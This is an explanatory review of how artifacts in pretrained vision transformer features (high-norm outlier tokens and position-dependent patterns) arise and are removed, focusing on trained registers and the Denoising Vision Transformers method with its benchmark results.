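# Removing Artifacts from Pretrained Vision Transformer Features Without Retraining

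## Vision transformer features, their artifacts, and the retraining fix of 2023

A vision transformer is a neural network that treats an image as a sequence of small square patches and computes a vector for each one. Laboratories pretrain these networks on millions or billions of images and release the weights. Others keep those weights frozen and use the vectors for tasks such as segmenting street scenes, estimating depth or finding objects. For these tasks, the full grid of patch vectors, called dense features, should reflect what the image shows at each place, but in many released models it does so only partly. A few patches have abnormally long vectors that describe the patch badly, and other patterns in the features depend on where patches sit on the grid, regardless of the image. Since 2023 researchers have known how to prevent the overlong vectors by training a model differently from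 the start. Retraining an existing model is expensive, so since January 2024 a line of work has tried to clean the features without retraining.

### From an image to patch tokens

A 448 by 448 pixel image divided into 14 by 14 pixel patches gives a grid of 32 rows and 32 columns, or 1,024 patches. The network multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to produce a fixed-length vector called a patch token. It also adds a learned vector called the CLS token to the sequence, which doesn't correspond to any patch and gathers information about the whole image.

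These tokens do not yet encode where each patch lies in the image, and the attention layers ignore token order. Most vision transformers therefore add a positional embedding to each token, a vector that depends on the patch's place in the grid and is the same for every image. Some newer models instead use the relative position of each pair of patches in the attention computation.

Then come the layers, about a dozen in small models and 40 in the largest ones discussed here. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, write the step from one layer to the next as

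$$z'_l = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{l-1})) + z_{l-1}, \qquad z_l = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_l)) + z'_l$$

Here $z_l$ stands for all the tokens after layer $l$, LN for layer normalization (which rescales each token to a standard size), MSA for multi-head self-attention and MLP for multi-layer perceptron. The plus signs mean that attention and the MLP each add something to a token's vector rather than overwrite it. The token is therefore a running sum, which the literature calls the residual stream. A positional embedding added before the first layer can persist to the last layer, and so can a very large addition in a middle layer.

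Attention moves information between tokens. Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. To update token A, the model takes the dot product of A's query with every token's key, scales the results, and applies a softmax to turn them into weights that sum to one. These weights set how much of each token's value flows into A. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content.

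The MLP works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, and its value after the nonlinear function is the neuron's activation. Each neuron adds its own fixed direction to the token's vector in proportion to its activation, so a few neurons with extreme activations can make the vector very long. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traces outlier tokens to such neurons.

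Most of the repair work concerns five models or model families:

- DINO (2021) learns without labels. A student network has to match a teacher network's output for different crops of the same image, and the loss acts only on the CLS token.
- DINOv2 (2023) adds a loss on the patches, for which the network predicts the features of masked patches, and trains on 142 million curated images.
- DINOv3 (2025) scales the recipe to 6.7 billion parameters and trains mainly on about 1.7 billion web images, selected from a pool of roughly 17 billion, then distils smaller versions from the large one.
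- CLIP (2021) trains an image encoder together with a text encoder so that images match their captions.
- OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP on public image–text data.

In a model name such as ViT-B/16, the letter after the hyphen gives the model's size (S, B, L and g for small, base, large and giant), and the number gives the width of its patches in pixels.

### Two kinds of artifact

A norm map colours each cell of the grid by the length, or norm, of its patch token. In an affected model, a few cells in areas such as sky or a blank wall are bright, while the rest of the map is uniformly dark. The bright cells mark outlier tokens, whose vectors are far longer than the others and no longer describe their own patches well.

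Position artifacts require a different visualization. Principal component analysis finds the three directions along which an image's tokens vary most, and a colour map shows them as red, green and blue, so that patches with similar features get similar colours. In these maps, Yang and colleagues found grid-like patterns in DINOv2, CLIP and the label-trained DeiT-III, including in small and base models, where no extreme norm reveals the artifact. They attribute the patterns to the positional embeddings. The pattern varies by model family. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, fed white noise to base-size models, so that any spatial structure in the features had to come from the model. The features showed a weak gradient from top to bottom in DINO, a pattern aligned with the grid in DINOv2, and smooth waves across the whole image in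 DINOv3.

Using colour maps as evidence requires some caution because the sign of each component and its assignment to a colour are arbitrary, so the same map has 48 possible versions. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) went through all 48 for their figures in *DINOv3* and printed the most compelling one.

The two faults have separate histories and can occur together. *ElasticDino* (2026) distinguishes the leakage of global information into patch features from the artifacts of positional encoding. It also warns that a model stripped of all positional information becomes much worse at judging where objects are relative to one another. A good correction therefore has to remove the positional artifacts while keeping the useful positional information.

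The literature also uses the word "artifact" for things other than these two. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found patches in DINOv2-L that drew very high attention from the CLS token but had ordinary norms, which they call high-attention tokens. Siméoni and colleagues describe another fault in DINOv3, in which a small set of feature dimensions takes huge values in every patch of every image. Removing those dimensions at inference changed performance little, and the model's final layer normalization already shrinks them.

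### Outlier tokens in the 2023 study

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) set off the repair work. It investigated why DINOv2 did badly with LOST, a method that finds objects by comparing patch features, even though LOST had worked well on DINO and DINOv2 beat DINO on segmentation and depth. Darcet and colleagues looked at the token norms and found two separate populations. In the giant DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had norms between 0 and 100, and a small group had far higher norms. They set the cutoff at 150 by eye, which classed 2.37 percent of tokens as outliers, and noted that the cutoff would differ for other models.

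In the 40-layer DINOv2 giant model, the outliers separated from the other tokens around layer 15. They emerged only after the first third of training. Of six DINOv2 sizes, from tiny to giant, only large, huge and giant had them. Model size alone cannot be the cause, however, because OpenCLIP and DeiT-III already showed artifacts at base size, and DINO showed none. Baxevanakis and colleagues later confirmed this with a wider set of models, in which OpenCLIP's base version had higher norms than its much larger huge version.

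Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours directly after the patch embedding, before any transformer layer, and found that outliers occurred on patches that closely resembled their surroundings. These patches are mostly uniform background and are more often near the border of the image than in the middle. In the released DINOv2, the distribution of outliers also had vertical stripes. The team attributed the stripes to the training code, which shrank the positional embeddings from a 16 by 16 grid to 7 by 7 without antialiasing. With antialiasing, the stripes vanished but the outliers remained.

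To learn what the outliers contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens. One model had to predict where on the grid a token came from. It was right for 41.7 percent of normal tokens and 22.8 percent of outliers, with an average error of 0.79 against 5.09 in distance. Another had to reconstruct the pixels of the patch, and its error rose from 18.38 on normal tokens to 25.23 on outliers. A classifier that had to name the content of the whole image from one token showed the reverse:

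| Token given to the classifier | ImageNet | Aircraft | Cars | Birds (CUB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS token | 86.0 | 87.3 | 91.5 | 91.3 |
| Normal patch token | 65.8 | 17.1 | 10.8 | 18.6 |
| Outlier token | 69.0 | 79.1 | 85.2 | 84.9 |

Classifiers trained on outlier tokens are slightly more accurate than those trained on ordinary patch tokens on ImageNet, and much more accurate on the fine-grained datasets. A classifier given an outlier token from a patch of empty sky can identify the type of aircraft nearly as well as one given the CLS token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store global information, which discards the local information those tokens held.

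The replication by Baxevanakis and colleagues supports the main finding. On the giant DINOv2, ImageNet classification accuracy was 50.0 percent with normal tokens and 68.3 percent with outliers, and the gap in position prediction was wider than in the original study. In OpenCLIP-B, outliers were again better for classification, by about ten points, and worse for pixel reconstruction. The evidence on position is weaker for that model, since a linear model correctly placed only 6.8 percent of normal tokens and 8.2 percent of outliers.

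In October 2026, Varma, Rufail and colleagues challenged the 2023 reading that high-norm tokens store global information. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, they trained sparse autoencoders, which break a vector down into a few interpretable features, on DINOv2 tokens. The features from high-norm tokens mostly concerned background and texture. Deleting the five most active of these features changed the similarity of the model's representation by only 0.31 percent, less than would be expected if the tokens stored global information. But the experiment used layer 8 of DINOv2-Small, a model in which Darcet and colleagues saw no outliers. Varma and colleagues counted the top 2.37 percent of tokens by norm as high-norm, a cutoff that selects tokens even when a model has no outliers. The 2023 reading is still better supported for large models.

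### Trained registers and their price

Darcet and colleagues added a few extra learned tokens, called registers, to the input. The registers give the model a separate place to store information. They are the same for every image and are discarded at the output. The team trained DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 from scratch, with and without registers, and in all three the registers removed the outliers from the patch tokens. The outliers' behaviour had moved to the registers. In a DINOv2 model with one register, that register gave 71.1 percent accuracy on aircraft classification, close to the 73.3 percent that the outliers gave in the model without registers. One register was enough to clear the maps of artifacts, but the team settled on four, which add less than 2 percent to the computation.

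The benefit of registers depended heavily on the task. For DINOv2, the segmentation score on the ADE20k dataset rose from 46.6 to 47.9, while the score for object discovery with LOST on the VOC 2007 dataset rose from 35.3 to 55.4. On the same object discovery test, DeiT-III rose from 11.7 to 27.1, but OpenCLIP fell from 38.8 to 37.1, probably because the experiment used its value vectors, in which the outliers hardly show. Two years later, in trial runs for the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues found that four registers again removed the outliers, but the segmentation score went from 53.2 to 53.0. Registers also do not remove the other kind of artifact, since Yang and colleagues still found weak patterns in the DINOv2 models trained with them.

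The practical drawback of registers is that they must be present from the start of training. A main training run for DINOv3 takes a million steps, each with 4,096 images, on 256 GPUs, and SigLIP 2, a widely used relative of CLIP, processed more than 40 billion image–text pairs in training. Few users of a released model can repeat that, and a retrained model has new features, so anything built on the old ones needs rebuilding. Of the four model families in the core tests of Baxevanakis and colleagues, only DINOv2 had a public version with registers, and Jiang and colleagues could find no open OpenCLIP model with registers to compare against. In May 2026, *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) still reported outliers in SigLIP 2 and used a remedy at inference time.

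### How researchers measure clean features

The most common test is linear probing, which freezes the model and trains a single linear layer to predict labels from its features. For segmentation, the layer assigns a class to each patch token, and the score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this divides the area where the prediction and the truth overlap by the total area they cover, and the results are averaged over the classes. For depth, the score is the root mean squared error, where lower is better.

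Object discovery involves no further training. Given one image, the method must draw one box around an object. CorLoc is the share of images in which that box and a true object box have an intersection over union of at least 0.5. Most CorLoc figures in this literature come from two methods, both of which usually use the final keys, the key vectors of the last attention layer.

LOST comes from Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*. It assumes that object patches resemble each other more than they resemble the background, and that the object covers less of the image than the background does. The steps are these:

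1. Link two patches if the dot product of their keys is zero or more.
2. Take the patch with the fewest links as the seed, since it probably lies on the object.
3. Among the patches with the fewest links (typically 100), add to the seed those that have a non-negative dot product with it.
4. Keep every patch in the image whose dot products with all these seeds sum to zero or more.
5. Draw the box around the connected region that contains the first seed.

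With DINO features, LOST reaches a CorLoc of 61.9 on VOC 2007. It can fail when an object fills most of the frame. It can also fail because of an outlier token. If a patch of sky no longer resembles the sky around it, it can have few links to other patches and be mistakenly selected as the seed.

TokenCut, by Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, uses the whole graph of patches at once. Two patches get an edge of weight 1 if the cosine similarity of their keys is at least 0.2, and otherwise a tiny weight of 0.00001. The algorithm then looks for the division into groups $A$ and $B$ that minimises

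$$\mathrm{Ncut}(A,B) = \frac{C(A,B)}{C(A,V)} + \frac{C(A,B)}{C(B,V)}$$

where $C$ sums the edge weights between two groups and $V$ is the set of all patches. The division should cut few strong edges without splitting off a mere handful of patches. An exact solution is out of reach, so TokenCut computes the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix problem derived from the graph, splits the patches at its mean value, and takes the side with the largest absolute entry as the object. The box goes around the largest connected region there. With DINO this gives 68.8 on VOC 2007.

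These tests differ in what they can detect. A linear layer can learn to give a disturbing direction no weight, and having 2 percent bad patches lowers mIoU only slightly. Cosine similarity, however, weights every direction equally. Lin and colleagues argue that if a position pattern makes up most of the variation between patches, the patches group by that pattern instead of by object. This is why a correction can add 20 points of CorLoc but only one point of mIoU to the same model.

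CorLoc figures from different papers are seldom directly comparable. Lin and colleagues ran TokenCut on the final keys of DINOv3-L and got 39.9 on VOC 2007. Siméoni and colleagues ran it on the output features of the largest DINOv3, chose the similarity threshold separately for each model, and got 66.1. The choice of attention heads also matters. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) reports that replacing the usual keys with a selection of heads from several layers improved DINOv2's result on VOC 2007 by 9.5 points.

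### Four degrees of intervention

Methods that repair an existing model differ in how much they change and in whether anything needs training.

| Intervention | What it does | What it keeps from one image to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed edit | Makes the same change to the forward pass, or to the finished features, for every image | A rule or a measured direction |
| Work on each image | Runs the model on several altered copies of the image, or solves an optimisation problem for it | No trained weights |
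| Small trained module | Adds a network that learns to turn the frozen model's features into cleaner ones | The weights of the module |
| Fine-tuning | Continues the training of some of the model's own weights | The changed weights |

In the comparisons that follow, a method counts as training-free only if it applies a fixed edit or processes each image separately, because only these two approaches train nothing across images. A fixed edit may still need a measurement beforehand. Lin and colleagues, for example, measure certain directions once on a noise image and then shrink them in the features of every real image, which adds almost no computation per image. Processing each image separately can be slow and can even involve gradient descent.

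Yang and colleagues offer two versions of their method. One fits a small network to a single image and yields clean features for that image only. The other uses many of these results as targets to train one transformer block, which then cleans the features of any new image in a single pass. Fine-tuning is closer to full retraining than either version, but still far short of training from scratch. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2024 repair of DINOv2 that used fine-tuning to avoid complete retraining.

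## Separating position artifacts from image content with neural fields (2024)

In January 2024, Yang and colleagues released Denoising Vision Transformers (DVT), a method that treats position artifacts as a signal added to the image content and tries to subtract it. DVT first performs a separate fit to each image, then trains a block to reproduce the results.

### Evidence for a positional origin

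The team first replaced the patch content in a pretrained DINOv2 with zeros, so that only the positional embeddings differed across the grid. The output still showed a pattern much like the artifacts in the features of a cat photograph. This similarity held through the model's layers, with the pattern varying slowly across the grid in shallow layers and changing sharply from patch to patch in deep ones. DINOv2 models from small to large had similar patterns.

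They then compared the standard DINOv2 with a version trained without positional embeddings, whose feature maps were smooth. Part of this result follows from the architecture. Attention ignores token order, so without positional embeddings the network cannot treat the left edge of an image differently from the right, and position artifacts cannot arise. The absence of other visible artifacts is more informative because the architecture does not rule them out.

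A third piece of evidence came from video, where the artifacts in the DINOv2 features stayed at roughly the same places in the frame while the scene changed.

Yang and colleagues measured how strongly the features are related to patch position using the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which ranges from 0 to 1 and captures both linear and nonlinear relationships between two variables. For each patch coordinate, horizontal and vertical, they computed the MIC with every feature dimension and kept the highest value, then averaged the two results. The figures below come from 100 ImageNet images.

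| Model | Raw features | Content part found by DVT | Artifact part found by DVT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| DeiT-III | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| CLIP | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

For DINOv2, denoising halved the correlation with position. The remaining 0.22 may not be leftover artifact, because the content of photographs also varies with position. If grass fills the bottom of a picture, any feature that responds to grass will correlate with height. The values for the artifact part are weaker evidence, since DVT builds that part from position alone. Yang and colleagues call the figures empirical indicators and note that no ground truth exists for these patterns.

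These results are strong evidence that the visible patterns require positional embeddings, but they don't show that the embeddings are the only cause. The zero input is unlike any training image, and the embeddings pass through every trained layer before the output, so the test cannot separate what the embeddings contribute from what the layers do with them. *What DINO saw* (2026) describes the positional link as a possible explanation, while *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025) reports that positional embeddings alone cannot fully account for the artifacts.

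Yang and colleagues also found affected patches with unusually short vectors in DeiT-III and CLIP. These patches appear as dark spots in a norm map. A search for unusually long vectors, as in the 2023 study of registers, would miss them.

### From driving scenes to single photographs

The idea of subtracting the pattern came from earlier work on self-driving cars. *EmerNeRF* (Yang, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2023) fitted a 3D model of a street, including its moving objects, to camera and lidar recordings from a single drive. It also gave each point in the 3D scene a DINOv2 feature, so that the model could distinguish a road from a building. As the car moved, a tree would appear at different pixels, but the pattern in the DINOv2 features stayed fixed in the image, so no consistent 3D scene could produce it. *EmerNeRF* therefore added one learnable 2D map, shared by all images, and modelled each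 observed feature as the scene's feature plus the map's value at that pixel.

They tested this on 120 driving sequences. In each one they labelled a tenth of the frames, averaged the features of each class, and classified points in the other frames by the nearest average. With raw DINOv2 features, accuracy was 45.13 percent, barely above the 44.60 percent for the older DINO. Removing the pattern raised DINOv2 to 62.05 percent and DINO to 55.74. Position artifacts had hidden most of DINOv2's advantage in this task. They had also lowered DINO's accuracy, even though its feature maps look clean. When each class counted equally, DINOv2 gained less, rising from 53.90 to 59.74 percent.

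DVT applies the same reasoning to a single photograph, with random crops in place of the moving camera. It writes the model's output as

$$\mathrm{ViT}(x) \approx f(x) + g(\text{position}) + h(x, \text{position})$$

where $f$ is the content, $g$ is the pattern that depends only on a patch's place in the grid, and $h$ covers whatever depends on content and place together. On its own, the equation rules nothing out, because $h$ could absorb the entire output. The separation comes from two assumptions about what happens when someone crops, resizes or mirrors the image. The content features should move with the objects and otherwise stay the same, while the artifact should stay at its place in the grid.

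### A toy example

Suppose that a feature is a single number and that the model sees two patches at a time. A strip of image has three pieces of content, A = 1, B = 2 and C = 4. The model adds 0 to whatever is in the left patch and 5 to whatever is in the right patch. Two shifted views of the strip then give these readings:

| View | Left patch | Right patch |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
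| B and C | 2 + 0 = 2 | 4 + 5 = 9 |

Given only the first view, with readings (1, 7), B could be 7 with no offset or 2 with an offset of 5. In the second view, with readings (2, 9), B appears on the left and reads 2. B has not changed, so the right-hand offset must be 5 larger than the left-hand one. Subtracting 5 from the right-hand readings gives A = 1, B = 2 and C = 4.

The method can recover content only up to a constant shared by all patches. Adding any constant to both offsets and subtracting it from every content leaves the readings unchanged, however many views there are. For example, offsets of 3 and 8 with contents of −2, −1 and 1 produce the same four readings. The differences between patches are still correct, but the length of a feature vector and the cosine similarity between two vectors both depend on that constant.

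Averaging the readings for each piece of content would not have worked here. It gives A = 1, B = 4.5 and C = 9, because A appeared only on the left and C only on the right. Averaging removes offsets only when every piece of content has appeared across the same range of positions.

In a real transformer, attention mixes information between patches, so the reading for B would also change a little with its neighbours. It might be 2.3 instead of 2 when B is next to C. The term $h$ is meant to capture effects that a sum of content and position cannot represent.

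### Fitting the fields to one image

DVT represents the image content with a neural field, a small network that takes a coordinate and returns the value of some quantity at that point. This semantics field, $\mathcal{F}$, takes a point in the original image and returns a feature vector of the same length as the model's own, which is 768 for a base-size model. Its design comes from *Instant Neural Graphics Primitives with a Multiresolution Hash Encoding* (2022), a computer-graphics method that combines a small network with tables of trainable vectors at several resolutions and can be fitted in seconds. DVT uses 16 resolutions, with grids from 16 by 16 to 1,024 by 1,024.

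The artifact field, $\mathcal{G}$, is a grid of learnable vectors, one for each patch position. The grid is 37 by 37 for models with 14-pixel patches. A third component, the residual predictor, is a three-layer network that takes a raw patch token and estimates the part of it that neither field captures.

The fitting works as follows:

1. Take 768 random crops of the image, each between 0.1 and 0.5 of its size, and mirror each with a probability of one half.
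2. Resize the crops to the model's input size, run the frozen model on each, and store the patch tokens. For 14-pixel patches, this gives about a million tokens.
3. Pick 2,048 stored tokens at random. For each one, look up $\mathcal{F}$ at the patch's place in the original image and $\mathcal{G}$ at its place in the crop's grid.
4. Add the two values, compare the sum with the stored token, and adjust the fields by gradient descent to reduce the difference.
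5. Repeat the last two steps until 20,000 iterations are complete, bringing in the residual predictor halfway through.

Let $y$ be the stored token, $\hat{y}'$ the sum of the two fields, and $\hat{\Delta}$ the predicted residual. The full reconstruction is $\hat{y} = \hat{y}' + \mathrm{sg}(\hat{\Delta})$, and the losses are

$$L_{\text{distance}} = 1 - \cos(y, \hat{y}) + \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2$$

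$$L_{\text{residual}} = \lVert \mathrm{sg}(y - \hat{y}') - \hat{\Delta} \rVert_2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lVert \hat{\Delta} \rVert_1$$

$$L_{\text{recon}} = L_{\text{distance}} + 0.1\, L_{\text{residual}} + 0.02\, L_{\text{sparsity}}$$

The first loss penalises errors in the vector's direction and value. The second trains the residual predictor to match what the fields leave unexplained, and the third keeps the predictor's output small. The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, means the optimiser treats the enclosed quantity as fixed. This stops the first loss from training the residual predictor directly. The predictor receives the raw token as input, so it could otherwise copy the token and leave nothing for the fields to learn.

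The optimisation has two phases of equal length. The first trains only $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{G}$, using the distance loss alone, so that they account for most of the output. The second keeps $\mathcal{G}$ fixed and trains $\mathcal{F}$ and the residual predictor with the full loss. $\mathcal{F}$ then gives the clean features. The process takes about 100 to 160 seconds per image, including the 768 passes through the vision transformer. Yang and colleagues used the same settings for every model, without tuning.

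This stage counts as training-free, but it depends heavily on the assumption that content looks the same in every crop. A crop that shows only a wheel gives the transformer less context than one that shows half the car, so the wheel's features may legitimately differ between the two. DVT must either fit a compromise between these features in $\mathcal{F}$ or absorb the difference in the residual.

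### How much each component contributes

Yang and colleagues tested the components separately on DINOv2-base without training a linear layer. For each VOC 2012 training image, they used the labels to average the features of each class, and stored the averages. They then classified every pixel of a validation image by its 20 nearest neighbours among the stored averages.

| Components in the fit | mIoU |
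|---|---|
| None (raw DINOv2 features) | 65.35 |
| Semantics field only | 67.81 |
| Semantics and artifact fields | 70.82 |
| Both fields and the residual predictor | 70.94 |

In DVT, the semantics field alone fits one feature per point to all the crops, a kind of averaging that adds 2.46 points. The explicit position map adds another 3.01 points, and the residual adds only 0.12. So for this model and this test, a fixed pattern added to the content describes the artifact well, and the artifact's interaction with the content matters little. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* later cleaned features with altered copies of an image, without fitting a field.

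The team tried between 32 and 1,024 crops, and more crops gave better results on downstream tasks. With few crops, the fields overfitted.

### A trained block for new images

Two minutes per image is acceptable for a small archive but too slow for live video. Yang and colleagues also warn that when images are denoised separately, features of the same kind of object can stop matching between images. They attribute this to sample bias. Another possible source is the constant that the toy example leaves undetermined, because each image is fitted separately and can end up with a different constant.

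The second stage addresses both problems. The team denoised 10,000 images from the VOC 2007 and VOC 2012 datasets, excluding the validation images, and stored each raw feature map with its clean counterpart. They then trained a single transformer block to predict the clean map from the raw one, using the distance loss from the first stage. The block sits after the frozen model and has its own learnable positional embeddings, which help it cancel the fixed pattern.

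This stage requires training a block whose weights are then used for every later image. Training takes about two hours on eight GPUs, but preparing the targets takes longer. Each image takes 100 to 160 seconds, so processing 10,000 one after another would take between 12 and 19 days, although the work is easy to split across machines. A smaller set may be enough, since the team got promising results with 100 to 1,000 denoised images.

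The choice of module turned out to matter. On VOC 2012 segmentation with linear probing, raw DINOv2-base scored 83.60 mIoU. Yang and colleagues trained four kinds of denoiser for it:

| Denoiser | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Three 1×1 convolutions | 82.15 |
| Three 3×3 convolutions | 83.27 |
| Transformer block without positional embeddings | 84.81 |
| Transformer block with positional embeddings | 84.84 |

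The 1×1 convolutions process each patch alone, and the 3×3 convolutions process a small neighbourhood. Both made the features worse, so extra trained parameters do not explain the gain. Recognising the artifact seems to require information from the whole grid. The block hardly needs its own positional embeddings, probably because the raw features already encode each patch's position. The team kept the embeddings because they made the feature maps look better.

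### Segmentation and depth

The main experiments use the trained block on base-size models. Darcet and colleagues found no outlier tokens in DINOv2 at this size, so the DINOv2 results mainly test the removal of position artifacts. The table gives linear probing scores before and after DVT. It reports mIoU for segmentation and, for depth on the NYU dataset, root mean squared error (RMSE) and relative error, which is the average error as a fraction of the true depth.

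| Model | VOC 2012 | ADE20k | Depth, RMSE | Depth, relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.60 → 84.84 | 47.29 → 48.66 | 0.4034 → 0.3943 | 0.1238 → 0.1200 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 83.64 → 84.50 | 48.22 → 49.34 | 0.3959 → 0.3880 | 0.1190 → 0.1157 |
| DINO | 63.00 → 66.22 | 31.03 → 32.40 | 0.5832 → 0.5780 | 0.1701 → 0.1731 |
| DeiT-III | 70.62 → 73.36 | 32.73 → 36.57 | 0.5880 → 0.5891 | 0.1788 → 0.1802 |
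| CLIP | 77.78 → 79.01 | 40.51 → 41.10 | 0.5598 → 0.5591 | 0.1679 → 0.1667 |
| EVA-02 | 71.52 → 73.15 | 37.45 → 37.87 | 0.6446 → 0.6243 | 0.1989 → 0.1964 |
| MAE | 50.24 → 50.53 | 23.60 → 23.62 | 0.6695 → 0.7080 | 0.2334 → 0.2560 |

EVA-02 learned to predict CLIP's features for masked patches, and MAE learned to reconstruct the pixels of masked patches. The model listed as CLIP is an open reproduction that its makers later fine-tuned on ImageNet labels.

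Segmentation improved for every model, though negligibly for MAE. DINOv2 gained 1.24 points on VOC 2012 and 1.37 on ADE20k. On both datasets, the denoised model without registers beat the untreated model with registers. DVT also improved the model with registers, by 0.86 points on VOC 2012 and 1.12 on ADE20k. The ADE20k results are more convincing because the denoiser was not trained on any of its images.

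The results for depth are mixed. Both versions of DINOv2 improved on both measures, as did CLIP and EVA-02. DeiT-III got slightly worse on both, and DINO improved on one and declined on the other. MAE, which had only weak artifacts, declined the most. A denoiser always alters the features, and when there is little to remove, the changes can hurt performance more than removing the artifacts helps.

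Yang and colleagues emphasize a comparison with larger models. On VOC 2012, the denoised DINOv2 base model scored 84.84, above the published 83.0 for the giant model, which is 13 times as large. But the raw base model already scored 83.60 in the team's own set-up, so this comparison is weak evidence for the benefit of denoising. The comparison is fairer on ADE20k, where the raw base model scored 47.29, below the published 47.7 for the large model and 49.0 for the giant one, and denoising raised its score to 48.66. For depth, denoising improved RMSE about as much as moving from the base to the large model did, while adding 8 percent to the base model's parameters; the large model has 3.5 times as many.

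A second set of scores comes from the team's model card for the released denoisers, of which AlphaNeural's *Denoising Vision Transformer (DVT)* is a copy. It confirms the segmentation gains for DINOv2 at three sizes:

| DINOv2 size | VOC 2012 | ADE20k | Depth, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.78 → 82.78 | 44.05 → 45.14 | 0.4340 → 0.4368 |
| Base | 83.52 → 84.92 | 47.02 → 48.54 | 0.3965 → 0.3811 |
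| Large | 83.43 → 85.25 | 47.53 → 49.80 | 0.3831 → 0.3826 |

The benefit for segmentation grew with model size, but the benefit for depth was clear only at base size. The paper's most striking gain, 3.84 points for DeiT-III on ADE20k, is only 0.73 in the model card's second set of scores. The depth results for weaker models also changed, with DeiT-III now slightly better after denoising and DINO slightly worse on both measures. The team noticed that the depth results could change with details of the denoiser's training, such as whether the block also processed the CLS token.

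The card also describes a third stage, in which the team fine-tuned all the weights of the original model on ImageNet images to match the denoiser's output. For DINOv2-base, this improved segmentation only slightly but helped more with depth. The VOC 2012 score rose from 85.17 with a denoiser trained on ImageNet to 85.33 after fine-tuning, while depth RMSE fell from 0.3832 to 0.3704.

### Object discovery and detection

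Denoising changed DINOv2 much more in tests that compare features directly. The project page, *DVT*, reports that the first three principal components of raw DINOv2 features mainly show position. The fifth component was the most useful for finding the object, and even that was noisy. After denoising, the second component picked out the object. The feature vectors also became longer on objects than on the background, although the losses don't require this.

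Yang and colleagues measured the effect with LOST, using the length of each feature vector as a sign of how prominent an object is. The scores are CorLoc for base-size models:

| Model | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 30.8 → 58.0 | 35.9 → 60.3 | 23.4 → 46.7 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 38.0 → 56.1 | 41.5 → 59.3 | 26.9 → 45.5 |

DVT raised one model's VOC 2007 score by 27.2 points, although it had raised the same model's mIoU by little more than one point. Before denoising, the public base model with registers scored only 7.2 points above the one without, far less than the 20-point gain that Darcet and colleagues reported for a large model trained on ImageNet-22k. After denoising, the model without registers was slightly ahead on all three datasets. Because the test used vector lengths, the scores are not directly comparable with LOST results based on keys.

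DVT removes positional information that object detection needs. A detector has to find every object of certain classes and give the coordinates of a box around each. When Yang and colleagues trained detectors on the frozen features, they had to add positional signals back to the denoised ones. DVT does not distinguish harmful positional information from useful positional information. It removes whatever stays at the same place in the grid across crops, including the signal that a later module uses to work out where a feature lies. A linear layer for segmentation can do without that signal because it labels each patch at a known location, but a detector has to work out the extent of an object and its distance from other patches. *ElasticDino* warns of this loss of positional information.

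With the positional signals restored, the benefit was small. DINOv2's mean average precision, a detection score that rewards finding objects without false alarms, rose from 81.4 to 81.9 on VOC 2007.

### What the team could not explain

Yang and colleagues call positional embeddings the primary source of the artifacts, but they also state that the underlying reason for the artifacts remains unclear. Artifacts appeared in models with three different kinds of positional embedding. MAE adds fixed sine waves to its tokens, while DINO, DINOv2, CLIP and DeiT-III add learned vectors. EVA-02 uses rotary embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position instead of adding anything to the tokens. However, EVA-02 is weaker evidence that artifacts arise with rotary embeddings, because it learned from CLIP's features and may have inherited its artifacts, which resemble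 CLIP's.

Artifact strength varied with the training method, even between models with the same kind of embedding. DINO and DINOv2 both use learned additive embeddings, but DINO's patterns are faint and DINOv2's are pronounced. The team suggested that future work examine whether the training signal acts on single patches or on the whole image. They also suggested position schemes that only adjust the attention scores, such as ALiBi, which adds a fixed bias according to the distance between tokens.

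Lin and colleagues have since found strong evidence that the training signal matters. They compared DINO with iBOT, which has the same architecture and training data but adds a loss on masked patches. When the inputs were white noise, a pattern that recurred from image to image made up 22 percent of the response in DINO's final keys and 68 percent in iBOT's. Positional embeddings cannot explain that difference, since both models have them. The share was 95 percent in DINOv3, which combines a patch loss with rotary embeddings. According to *What DINO saw*, DINOv3's makers chose rotary embeddings ostensibly to keep position from leaking into the features.

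## Repairing weights, attention or single tokens to remove outliers (2024 to 2025)

DVT removes patterns that stay at the same place in the grid, but outlier tokens fall on different patches in each image, so a fixed map of positions cannot cancel them. Between July 2024 and October 2025, one team tried to remove them by adjusting the model's weights, another by changing the attention in the last layer, and two more by replacing each outlier token with an average of its neighbours.

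### Outliers that share a direction

In *SINDER*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) studied the giant DINOv2 model on 500 ImageNet images. Outlier tokens had an average norm of 434.0, compared with 57.6 for normal tokens. The outliers also nearly all pointed the same way. Within an image, the average angle between two outliers was 3.1 degrees, compared with 72.8 degrees for patch tokens in general. Between images, the average outliers were only 5.5 degrees apart.

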